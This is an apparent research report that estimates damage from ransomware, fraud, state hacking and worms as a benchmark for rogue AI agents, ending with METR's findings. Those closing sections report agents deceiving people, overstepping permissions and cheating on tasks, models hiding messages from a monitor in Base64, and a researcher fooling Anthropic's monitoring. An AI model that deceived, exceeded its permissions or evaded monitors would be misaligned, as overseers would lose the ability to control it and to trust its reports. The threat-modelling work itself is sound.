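Crews' income per claimed attack fell by about 39% in 2025, as total payments fell by 8% and claimed attacks rose by 50%. However, this compares an early estimate of payments for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The fall will be about a third if the 2025 total reaches $900 million, as Chainalysis expects, and it is also about a third when comparing the first estimates for both years.

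The number of attacks is the less reliable figure in the calculation. Arete, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. If they did this more in 2025 than in 2024, attacks rose by less than 50% and income per attack fell by less than calculated. The fall itself is fairly certain, because the negotiators have also seen it in their own cases. Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) reports a record low payment rate for the second quarter of 2026.

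FinCEN's figures for 2024 imply an average payment of about $497,000 per incident, 3.2 times the median of $155,257. This ratio is rough because the median is for single transactions, while one incident can involve several, and some incidents involved no payment.

The ratio of the average payment to the median can also change quickly. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, reported an average payment of $1,880,612 and a median of $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, a ratio of 12.5 (*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). The changes it reported imply that the ratio was a little over two one quarter earlier. A handful of very large payments caused the increase, many of them from law firms that feared their clients' secrets would be published.

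FinCEN's median ransom payment for 2024 is twelve times Chainalysis's, probably because Chainalysis traces many small payments that banks don't report. Multiplying FinCEN's average payment by Chainalysis's payment rate gives an expected income of about $140,000 per attack, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Crews also differ widely in how much they take. Between 2022 and 2024, FinCEN linked 353 incidents and $395 million to the ALPHV/BlackCat group, or about $1.1 million per incident. It linked 202 incidents to a type of ransomware called Phobos, which brought in about $66,000 per incident. Ten of the 267 types it identified took roughly 70% of the money, so an average across crews mostly describes the successful ones.

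### Conti from the inside

Conti was one of the most successful ransomware groups. It attacked at least 700 companies, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022). Researchers know more about its daily life than about any comparable group's. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher published almost two years of the group's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (2023) analyses more than 168,000 of these messages and traces payments through the Bitcoin addresses in them.

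The chats contain 463 different user names. A manager called Mango sent Conti's leader a list of 81 people and their pay. The list had 52 people in the main team, 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to find its weaknesses), six researchers, four people who gathered public information about targets, and three in a new team. Their pay totaled $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. By headcount, Conti was closer to RAND's OC4, the level of many state-backed groups, than to OC3, the level of a team of ten professionals.

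Krebs on Security (2022), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, describes the ransomware group Conti as much like an ordinary software company. It had a human resources department, departmental budgets and a five-day week, with staggered shifts so someone was always on duty. Programmers wrote the malicious code, testers checked it against antivirus products every few hours, administrators ran the servers and hackers broke into companies. Conti recruited on ordinary job sites as well as criminal forums, and some of its staff did not know what their employer did.

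Outsiders called affiliates did much of the hacking, using Conti's software and splitting each ransom with its core group. The researchers found 17 payments that the recipients had split by an exact percentage. The core group kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%, and the affiliate took the rest.

Krebs on Security judged Conti highly effective but "remarkably inefficient". Staff complained of working for days without sleep, and many left. Rival groups tried to poach senior members. Several times a week someone asked for money to pay an overdue bill for servers or web addresses. When managers forgot to pay, Conti could lose control of computers it had already infected. Mango complained that victims sometimes waited half a day for a reply. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published the group's training manuals.

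According to *Money Over Morals*, Conti's most important members seem to have been the managers who coordinated the work, paid wages and approved expenses. A human-level agent with good hacking skills would match one of Conti's specialists but lack the organisation that made those specialists profitable.

### Income per worker

Chainalysis traced $180 million in 2021 ransoms to Conti, nearly 30% of all the ransomware payments it had then identified for that year. The amount per worker depends on which money and which people are counted.

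| Income per year | Workers | Income per worker-year |
|---|---|---|
| All ransoms: $180 million | 81 on Mango's list | $2.2 million |
| Core group's 20% share: $36 million | 81 on Mango's list | $440,000 |
| All ransoms: $180 million | 463 user names | $390,000 |
| Ransoms traced in *Money Over Morals*: about $39 million | 463 user names | $84,000 |

The two middle figures are both roughly $400,000, and they at least match the money to the people who earned it. The highest figure is too high because it credits the salaried staff with money that went to affiliates. The researchers behind the lowest figure could trace only some of the payments, so it is an underestimate.

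That agreement is partly luck. Some members used more than one name, and high turnover meant that far fewer than 463 people worked for Conti at any one time, so the true income per worker may be higher. It may also be lower, because some affiliates never joined the leaked chats and Mango's list covered only one part of the organisation. Krebs on Security reports that salaried staff rose from 62 to 87 within two weeks in July 2021. A fair range is perhaps $200,000 to $1 million per worker, for one of the most successful crews.

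A group's average revenue per worker also overstates what one more worker adds. Conti paid its staff about $22,000 a year each and could usually hire more programmers at that salary when it needed them. A rogue agent that did one Conti programmer's job would have saved the group that salary. To bring in the average revenue, the agent would also have to replace a share of everything else the group relied on, including its managers, infected computers and affiliates.

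Fraud crews have left no comparable payroll, but arrests give some idea of their scale. The FBI describes a call centre near Delhi that took more than $48.7 million from over 600 Americans, and police arrested six people when they raided it. In San Diego the FBI pursued a network that took about $40 million from over 500 older people, and 19 alleged members were arrested. That is about $8 million per suspect in India and $2 million in San Diego. Both figures are far too high as estimates of income per worker-year, because police rarely catch everyone and the losses may have built up over several years.

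### From income to harm

In email fraud, the victim loses about what the criminal gains, plus the time spent dealing with the fraud, so the ratio of harm to criminal income is close to one. Ransomware is different because most of the harm comes from halted operations and repairs, which the victim bears whether or not it pays the ransom.

Figures in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) suggest that ordinary attacks do four to five times as much harm as the attackers earn. The security company surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered an attack. The average recovery cost was $1.7 million. Of the organisations whose data the attackers had locked, 48% paid, and the median payment was $769,000, so the attackers earned about $370,000 per victim. The true ratio is probably lower, because this estimate uses the median payment instead of the average. The data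 also has the usual weaknesses of surveys, and most respondents worked for larger organisations than the typical victim.

The ratio of harm to criminal income is far higher in the worst cases. In February 2024, an affiliate of the ransomware group ALPHV/BlackCat brought down the systems of Change Healthcare, which handles payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid a $22 million ransom, its chief executive told Congress, and later put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. That is about $140 of harm for every dollar the attackers received, not counting losses at the clinics and pharmacies that went weeks without being paid.

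In 2025 a cyberattack shut down the assembly lines of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyber incidents, estimated the cost at about £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) and found that the attack had harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The estimate includes lost business at the victim and its suppliers, the emergency response, and the cost of rebuilding computer systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains. The attackers' earnings are not public. If they received as much as Change Healthcare's attackers did, the estimated cost would be more than 110 times what they earned.

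Comparing the harm from a single attack with a full year's income avoids this problem. The Jaguar Land Rover attack alone cost three times the income that Chainalysis counted for all ransomware crews worldwide in 2025. According to Krebs on Security, Conti's May 2021 attack on Ireland's health service cost more than $600 million, over three times the income that Chainalysis traced to Conti that year. The ratio of harm to income was therefore at least three, both for Conti in 2021 and for ransomware as a whole in 2025, and the many other attacks in those years must make it higher.

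The usable multipliers for converting a crew's income into the damage it does range from about three to about 140. The lower end suits estimates of the damage from a year of ordinary attacks. The upper end comes from a case that is famous because it was so costly, so applying it to an average income would give a figure that is far too high. For extreme cases, it is better to start by asking how many other organisations would stop working if the victim's systems went down.

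### What keeps crews from growing

Breaking into a company's network is no longer the hard part, because crews can buy entry from access brokers, criminals who specialise in getting in and selling access. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware crews took. The average price of entry to one victim fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the security firm Darkweb IQ gave to Chainalysis. Entry with high-level permissions still costs much more, but the price of ordinary access should have risen if a shortage of hacking skill were holding crews back. An agent whose main strength was breaking in would offer crews something they can already buy cheaply.

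The share of victims who pay fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to the Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Companies have better backups, and they have learned that paying a group to keep stolen data private gives them little protection. When police broke into the LockBit group's systems in 2024, they found data that the group had kept after victims paid to have it deleted. SC Media reports that Proofpoint found 22% of the British organisations that paid faced another demand.

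In early 2021, the CL0P group bought a secret flaw in a widely used file transfer product, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars, and used it to steal data from more than 100 organisations at once. About a quarter of them paid, and CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes four more campaigns that used the same method, the latest in 2025, and argues that it has become much less effective.

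Some crews have responded by choosing victims who hold more sensitive information. The Silent Ransom group tricks lawyers by email and telephone, steals confidential files and threatens to publish them. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that several groups are now studying the profiles of senior partners on law firms' websites, and forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the top 100 US firms before it winds down. These attacks need little technical skill, but the attackers have to research each target and be convincing on the phone.

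Negotiation takes skilled labour as well. A crew has to work out what each victim can afford, reply promptly and make its threats believable. Arete has seen crews contact victims' employees and customers, and read stolen files so they can describe exactly what they will publish. Chainalysis mentions groups that were already experimenting with AI negotiators in mid-2025.

Laundering seems to expose ransomware crews to being traced more than it limits how much money they can move. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Ransomware income is about 1% of the total laundered, so there is plenty of capacity. But each transfer leaves a trace. *Money Over Morals* found that over 90% of identified payments to Conti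 came through two sources, one of them a regulated US exchange.

Fraudsters who need bank accounts are more exposed. In 2025 the FBI and its partners tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money. In one case, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property sent $1.3 million to a false account, which the bank froze. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the bank recognised it and raised the alarm. A crew or an agent that reuses an account can lose all the money that victims send there.

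Police action has cut crews' income, though the effect may not last. Police disrupted ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit two months later. FinCEN links these operations to the fall in ransom payments from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, but the number of incidents fell by only 2%. ALPHV/BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare just two months after the police operation against it. As the large groups broke up, smaller ones took their place, and some analysts now count as many as 85. Connolly (2026) reports in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* that activity has reached new highs, and Pérez-Alonso (2026) asks in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* whether the main international effort against ransomware still has enough momentum.

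AI agents could help these crews most directly by relieving their shortage of workers. Conti was always recruiting, and it had to dismiss many employees at a time after its own security breaches. The investment scams need so many people to chat with victims that the organisations running them force trafficked people to do it. An agent that could hold these conversations would remove that limit on fraud, which is one reason people suggest email fraud as a way for agents to pay for their own computing power.

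Ransomware crews claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 but earned no more money, which suggests that extra labour would raise their income less than one might expect. More attacks can still do more harm, because a company that refuses to pay has to rebuild its systems anyway. Crews choose victims who can pay, and some say they avoid hospitals. An agent that did not need the money could ignore both considerations and choose the victims whose failure would do the most damage.

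## How much damage do state-backed hacking groups do?

State-backed hacking groups are a useful comparison for rogue agents, which might also want something other than money. A ransomware crew has to make money from its victims, usually within weeks, but a government-funded group can spend a year getting into one network and take nothing that anyone could sell. The damage these groups do is hard to reduce to a single figure. It ranges from a few hours without electricity to about $10 billion from one piece of malware, and there is no agreed estimate of what the largest spying operations cost their victims.

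### How a long intrusion unfolds

Most long intrusions follow the same course. The attackers first learn who works at the target, what software it runs and which suppliers it trusts. They get in through a software flaw, a deceived employee or a supplier. They then install a back door, a hidden way to return, and move from machine to machine collecting passwords and permissions until they reach what they came for. They relay their commands through hacked computers in other countries to avoid being traced. Spying, theft and sabotage differ mainly in the last step, and attackers who reach it can often still choose among them.

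Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins for victims and records how long each intruder went unnoticed. The 2025 figures in the table come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), and the 2024 figure comes from the previous edition.

| Intruders | Time before discovery |
|---|---|
| Attackers who announced themselves, mostly ransomware crews (2024) | 5 days (median) |
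| All intruders (2025) | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage groups (2025) | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers (2025) | 122 days (median) |
| Users of BRICKSTORM, a back door for spying (2025) | 393 days (average) |

Criminals are found sooner partly because they have to reveal themselves to get paid. In 44% of the ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. The North Korean workers, who had logins from their employers, stayed hidden as long as the spies did. An AI agent deployed inside a company might also stay hidden that long.

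The BRICKSTORM back door goes undetected for so long because attackers install it on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Many companies keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the back door, they can no longer tell how the intruder got in or what was taken. All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, which are probably the longest.

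### SolarWinds and the price of a secret

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to the company's chief executive, cited in *Cybersecurity* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The hackers first put test code into Orion, the company's network monitoring software. From February 2020 they hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds later sent out with its updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received it, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The security firm FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about 22 months after the hackers first entered SolarWinds, and traced it to Orion.

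The hackers then broke further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1% of the 18,000 customers that received the update. They wanted to read government and corporate secrets, and most customers had none worth the risk of discovery. The hackers could have used the same back door to wipe every machine it reached, so their aims limited the damage far more than their access did.

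The number of people the operation required is disputed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in February 2021 that it had probably needed "at least a thousand" skilled engineers. Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) quotes Smith explaining that Microsoft estimated the number from the engineering steps it could see, but he did not give the calculation.

The number may be too high. The hackers rewrote only about 4,000 lines of Orion's code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. They also had precedents to learn from. The Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust Report Summary* (2021) finds that the operation shared traits with at least seven major attacks on software suppliers in the previous decade. Microsoft also had a reason to favour a high number, because the hackers had got into some of its own cloud systems and a company looks less careless losing to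 a thousand engineers than to fifty. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, later reported that the hackers had used a weakness in a Microsoft product that one of the company's employees had warned about.

A thousand people isn't an absurd figure, though, because writing the back door was a small part of the work. The hackers also had to run a network of servers and search more than a hundred organisations without being noticed, and a thousand people would be about nine per victim. Whether SolarWinds belongs at OC4 or OC5 on RAND's scale depends on how many people worked on it. The number matters less in a comparison with one agent, since even 200 people working for two months would put in about 64,000 hours.

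Nobody has a good figure for what the operation cost its victims. In January 2021 the security ratings firm BitSight and the risk modelling firm Kovrr estimated insured losses of $90 million, but this leaves out stolen government secrets, which are not insured. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate of $760 million for an earlier espionage case, the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. That hack exposed background checks on more than 20 million people. Such an estimate can include the cost of repairing systems and protecting the people exposed, but it can hardly include the value to a foreign intelligence service of knowing who holds a US security clearance and who is in debt.

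The harm from state-backed spying, like the harm from insiders stealing secrets, depends on what the recipient does with the information, perhaps years later. Because spying is a large part of what state groups do, the estimate of their financial damage is the least certain of the three classes. For a rogue agent with no government to pass secrets to, the clean-up cost is probably the more relevant part of the loss, and it is also the measurable part.

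### North Korea's thefts

The damage from theft is much easier to measure in dollars. North Korean hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, out of more than $3.4 billion stolen in total, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. North Korea's total was $681 million higher than in 2024, but $1.5 billion of it came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February. Without that theft, North Korea would have stolen about $520 million, less than half of what it stole in 2024.

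Cryptocurrency thefts have a heavy tail, like other cyber losses. Garcia, citing Chainalysis's analysis in Asia Times, reports that three thefts accounted for more than two thirds of the money stolen in 2025, and that the largest was more than 1,000 times the median theft.

The hackers reached Bybit through a supplier. They tampered with the wallet software the exchange used, so that its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The Record reports that some of North Korea's fake IT workers help with other thefts by getting jobs at cryptocurrency companies and passing on information or leaving back doors for the hackers.

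State backing helps hackers most after the theft. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within days, but this did little to stop the thieves from laundering the money. North Korean hackers typically move stolen funds through Chinese-language laundering services in amounts of about $500,000, which is less than most criminals move at a time.

A lone thief has a harder time laundering what he steals. Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 and took about 120,000 bitcoins, then worth about $71 million. He had moved only about a fifth of them by the time US police arrested him in 2022, but Bitfinex and its customers still lost the full amount. An agent that could steal but not launder might do as much harm to its first victim as a state group with the same access, though it would have less money for the next attack.

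### Volt Typhoon and Ukraine's power grid

Some state-backed groups break into networks without stealing or damaging anything. One Chinese state group, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon in 2023, got into the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water companies. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies reported that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. It was in the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days. Many of its targets had little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

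The measurable damage from Volt Typhoon so far is the cost of finding and removing the intruders. The potential damage is far larger, but it depends on a political decision to attack, and a state might hold back partly for fear of escalation. A loss figure for Volt Typhoon would therefore be close to zero for reasons that may not apply to an AI agent with the same access.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid show what can happen when a state does act. In December 2015, Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The hackers had been inside the electricity companies' networks for more than six months. Engineers restored power by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. A year later, the same unit used purpose-built malware to black out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In April 2022, during the full-scale invasion,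 Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempt before it caused an outage.

This is little damage for months of skilled work. Equipment differs from one substation to the next, so the attackers have to learn each system, and people on site can override the computers. Sandworm has not managed to permanently damage large transformers, which would be much worse because replacements can take a year or more to arrive.

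### WannaCry and NotPetya

Sandworm did far more damage in 2017 with a worm, a type of malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. North Korean hackers had launched another worm, WannaCry, six weeks earlier, and it had spread quickly. Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for its own spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and published it in April 2017.

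The WannaCry worm locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom for each. After seven hours a security researcher registered a web address he had found in its code. This worked as a kill switch because the worm checked that address before locking a machine's files and stopped if it got an answer. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion. The attackers collected about $140,000 in ransoms, so the damage was at least 7,000 times their income.

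NotPetya began spreading on 27 June through an update to accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread only within organisations' internal networks, but reached other countries because foreign companies had linked their Ukrainian offices to their main systems. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one copy survived on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline.

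The best estimate of NotPetya's cost comes from a 2023 study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti examine in detail. Eight large companies outside Ukraine reported combined direct losses of $1.8 billion. Companies further down their supply chains lost another $7.3 billion in revenue compared with similar firms, or about 80% of the total. The total leaves out Ukrainian companies, although three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but it overstates the damage if rivals picked up the lost sales.

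A second method starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its annual output. Halstead and Righetti convert this to a cost per infected computer, adjust it for incomes in each country and get a world total of about $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less and settle on about $10 billion in damage. They think NotPetya and WannaCry may be the two most expensive cyberattacks ever.

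The team behind NotPetya may have been small. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Sandworm officers over NotPetya and the blackouts of 2015 and 2016, though others surely took part. The unit's blackouts lasted a few hours, while NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage, mainly because thousands of companies ran software with the same weaknesses, whereas each substation needed separate work.

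### Could a worm do $100 billion of damage?

Both worms could have done more damage, but WannaCry had a kill switch, Sandworm aimed NotPetya at one country, and Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before the first attack. Halstead and Righetti compare four calculations and estimate that worst-case versions released in 2017 could have done about $100 billion of damage.

| Starting point | Calculation | Result |
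|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's speed | The worm keeps spreading for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya's cost to Ukraine | 0.5% of world output | $408 billion |
| Computers NotPetya destroyed | 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market | A worm infects 250,000 to 613,000 companies | $85 billion to $193 billion |

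In the first calculation, WannaCry's infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours after the moment when the kill switch stopped them. After *t* more hours the number of infected machines is

$$I(t)=230{,}000\times 2^{\,t/1.2}$$

Six more hours of spread would mean between 7 and 8 million infections and, at a constant cost per machine, $66 billion in damage. In thirteen hours, the worm would infect all of the roughly 400 million computers that ran a vulnerable version of Windows. Halstead and Righetti do not believe the higher figures, because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as defenders unplug their computers. The cost per machine also falls as infections rise, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have closed, so losing the rest adds less damage.

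The second and third calculations rely on statements by Ukrainian officials in a single news article. In the same article, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums arbitrary. The third calculation also contains an arithmetic error. Five per cent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, which at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion. The corrected figure is closer to $100 billion, and it still excludes all lost business.

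The damage estimate therefore depends mostly on the Lloyd's scenarios from 2019. They describe a worm that arrives by email, spreads through a company's network and then sends itself to everyone in the victims' address books. In the mildest scenario, it locks about 30 million computers and costs $85 billion, or $2,800 per computer. Most of that cost is lost business, and Lloyd's does not fully explain how it estimated how long the stoppages would last.

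The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 provides a rough check on the figure of $2,800 per computer for a destructive worm. A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, or about $640 for every computer that crashed worldwide. The true cost per computer was higher because smaller and foreign companies lost money too. The update destroyed no files and most victims recovered within days, so a figure of $2,800 for a destructive worm seems reasonable. The number of infections is less certain than the cost per computer.

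That number may also be harder to reach now. Windows 10 stopped WannaCry, and modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine trying to contact thousands of others. Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for the damage from a major worm today. The top of that range assumes an attacker who can get past these defences.

### Were exploits the bottleneck?

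Halstead and Righetti argue that the scarce ingredient in both worms was what they call an elite exploit, one that works on widely used software, gives the attacker a high level of control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. If they are right, a lone agent of ordinary professional skill could not have built either worm without the leak.

The timing of the WannaCry and NotPetya worms suggests that the leak of NSA hacking tools made them possible. Both appeared within eleven weeks of the leak, and one data set of major worm attacks lists no others since 2009. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the leaked tool that both worms used to spread, while file-locking software like WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools, but it did no damage and its unknown author soon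 shut it down.

But thousands of criminals and hobbyists could download the same tools, and none of them launched anything comparable before most companies had patched the flaw. WannaCry was full of errors, even though a state group wrote it. Building a working worm around a finished exploit was evidently hard too. Halstead and Righetti accept this, and estimate that WannaCry took from 3 to 25 months of one person's work.

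NotPetya's damage depended less clearly on the leaked NSA hacking tools than WannaCry's did. NotPetya entered through a software supplier, and once inside a network it could use stolen passwords to infect even computers that had been patched against the leaked exploit. Sandworm, the Russian group behind the attack, began developing it in December 2016, four months before the public leak, though it may have obtained the tools early. Russia may also have had elite exploits of its own that it preferred to save for spying. In that case, the leak let Sandworm attack without using those up.

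Halstead and Righetti asked experts and practised forecasters how likely different attackers were to complete each task within a year. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the median expert estimate, the median forecaster estimate and Halstead and Righetti's own estimate.

| Attacker | Could develop an elite exploit | Could build the rest of the worm |
|---|---|---|
| One professional hacker | 0% to 0.5% | 0% to 8% |
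| Ten experienced hackers | 1% to 25% | 5% to 50% |
| 100 state hackers | 27% to 70% | 55% to 100% |
| 1,000 state hackers | 94% to 95% | 98% to 100% |

Only four experts and 13 forecasters answered these questions, and the experts disagreed widely: some put 100 state hackers' chance of success below 5%, others above 50%. Still, every group rated the exploit as at least about as hard as the rest. Both tasks look close to impossible for a lone professional. Even on the most generous of the three estimates, at least 92% of lone professionals who were given an elite exploit would fail at the rest.

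Less powerful exploits are common. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and that on average they were using a new flaw about a week before the software's maker released a patch. Many of those flaws are in specialised network equipment, which makes them valuable for spying but limits how far a worm that used them could spread. Elite exploits may not stay scarce. Halstead and Righetti finished their survey before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that AI had become much better at writing exploits, and they now consider the respondents' forecasts for AI too conservative.

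### What a state provides

A state group can spend money and people on tools it may never use. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of developing one elite exploit at $100,000 to $10 million, whereas RAND's lone professional has $10,000 for a whole operation. The NSA used EternalBlue secretly for at least five years. A state with several such exploits can lose one and carry on. A rogue agent could use exploits that others have leaked, but those lose value quickly as users install patches. Halstead and Righetti think about 90% of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months.

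Like recruited spies, state hackers have a government that chooses their targets and uses what they steal. An agent without that support would be a worse spy, but not necessarily less destructive. NotPetya did much of its damage in places its makers do not seem to have intended to hit, including Russian companies, and better targeting would have reduced the harm to the rest of the world.

Finally, a state protects its hackers from arrest. The six Sandworm officers were in Russia, out of reach of US police, when the United States charged them. North Korea's thieves can keep laundering money for years after the FBI has named them. A rogue agent would have no government to refuse an extradition request or replace the servers that police shut down, which would make a five-year intrusion like Volt Typhoon's hard to sustain. This protection matters much less to an attacker who needs only a few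 hours. WannaCry had done most of its damage by the end of its first day, and the US government did not formally blame North Korea until seven months later.

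## How close are today's AI agents to a competent human attacker?

The records of human attackers are a fair guide to a rogue agent only if the agent could do what those people did. In autumn 2025 many experts doubted that it could. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described the early results of telling an AI to break into a network as "not zero, but they're not great". By December 2026 a model had broken into a well-secured test network in all twelve of its attempts. But agents are much worse at some other parts of an attacker's work.

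### A forecast of 2028 to 2030

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a forecast by Ee, Rosen and colleagues of when AI systems could run whole hacking campaigns without human help. It sets the threshold at OC3 on RAND's scale, roughly the capability of ten experienced hackers working for several months, because attackers at that level can do serious damage to well-defended targets. To meet it, a system would need professional hacking skills and would also have to find its own money and computing power, coordinate its copies and avoid being shut down.

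The forecast extends a trend in "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes half the time. Ee and colleagues took one working month, about 192 hours, as the target. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *T* months, the wait in months is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{192}{h}$$

Software engineering stood in for the skills needed to run an operation, and the hacking figures came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. The resulting dates were late 2028 for software engineering and spring 2030 for hacking.

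Both dates now look too late. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking from eight months to 4.7. It also puts the doubling time for METR's software tasks at 4.2 months. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with these doubling times.

| Skill | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Original forecast | With the newer rate |
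|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6 h 34 min (December 2025) | 4.9 | Late 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| Hacking | 1 h 20 min (mid-2025) | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2028 |

The new hacking date is approximate because AISI's 4.7-month doubling time is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, not 50%. The seven-month doubling time used for software was already too slow when the forecast came out. Ee and colleagues note that the best agents' horizon grew from 11 minutes in June 2024 to more than six and a half hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every four months.

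Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. AISI can't say by how much, because its test tasks are too short. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on computing power.

The target of one working month is also debatable. Ten hackers working for three months put in thirty times as much labour, so an agent that had to do all of it as one task would need about five more doublings. It probably wouldn't have to, since human crews divide the work too. A 50% success rate may be too low for steps that allow only one attempt. At 80% reliability, the software horizon in December 2025 was 55 minutes, and starting from there moves the projected date from autumn 2027 to summer 2028.

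Time horizons are also weak evidence about skills that the tasks don't test, such as staying hidden or changing plans when defenders respond. An agent needs all of these skills to run a campaign alone, so it can't do so until the slowest one to improve is good enough.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR tested some of those neglected skills in its Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The companies could redact private information or withdraw without anyone being told, so the published account may be more favorable to them than the full evidence.

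METR assessed agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' reports of their own use of agents. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

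On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. Some apparent successes on the longest tasks also turned out to be cheating, which makes the agents' skill harder to judge.

The closest comparison with a human attacker came from the test of opportunity. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, and he disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. The models were bad at the same job. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) recounts that some tried to hide messages from an AI monitor by writing them in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitor could read just as easily. Rein also compiled 16 effective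 and 16 ineffective strategies for getting round the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

Rein's one big advantage over a model was that he could plan in private. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes. The models of early 2026 had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, and the companies could read that writing.

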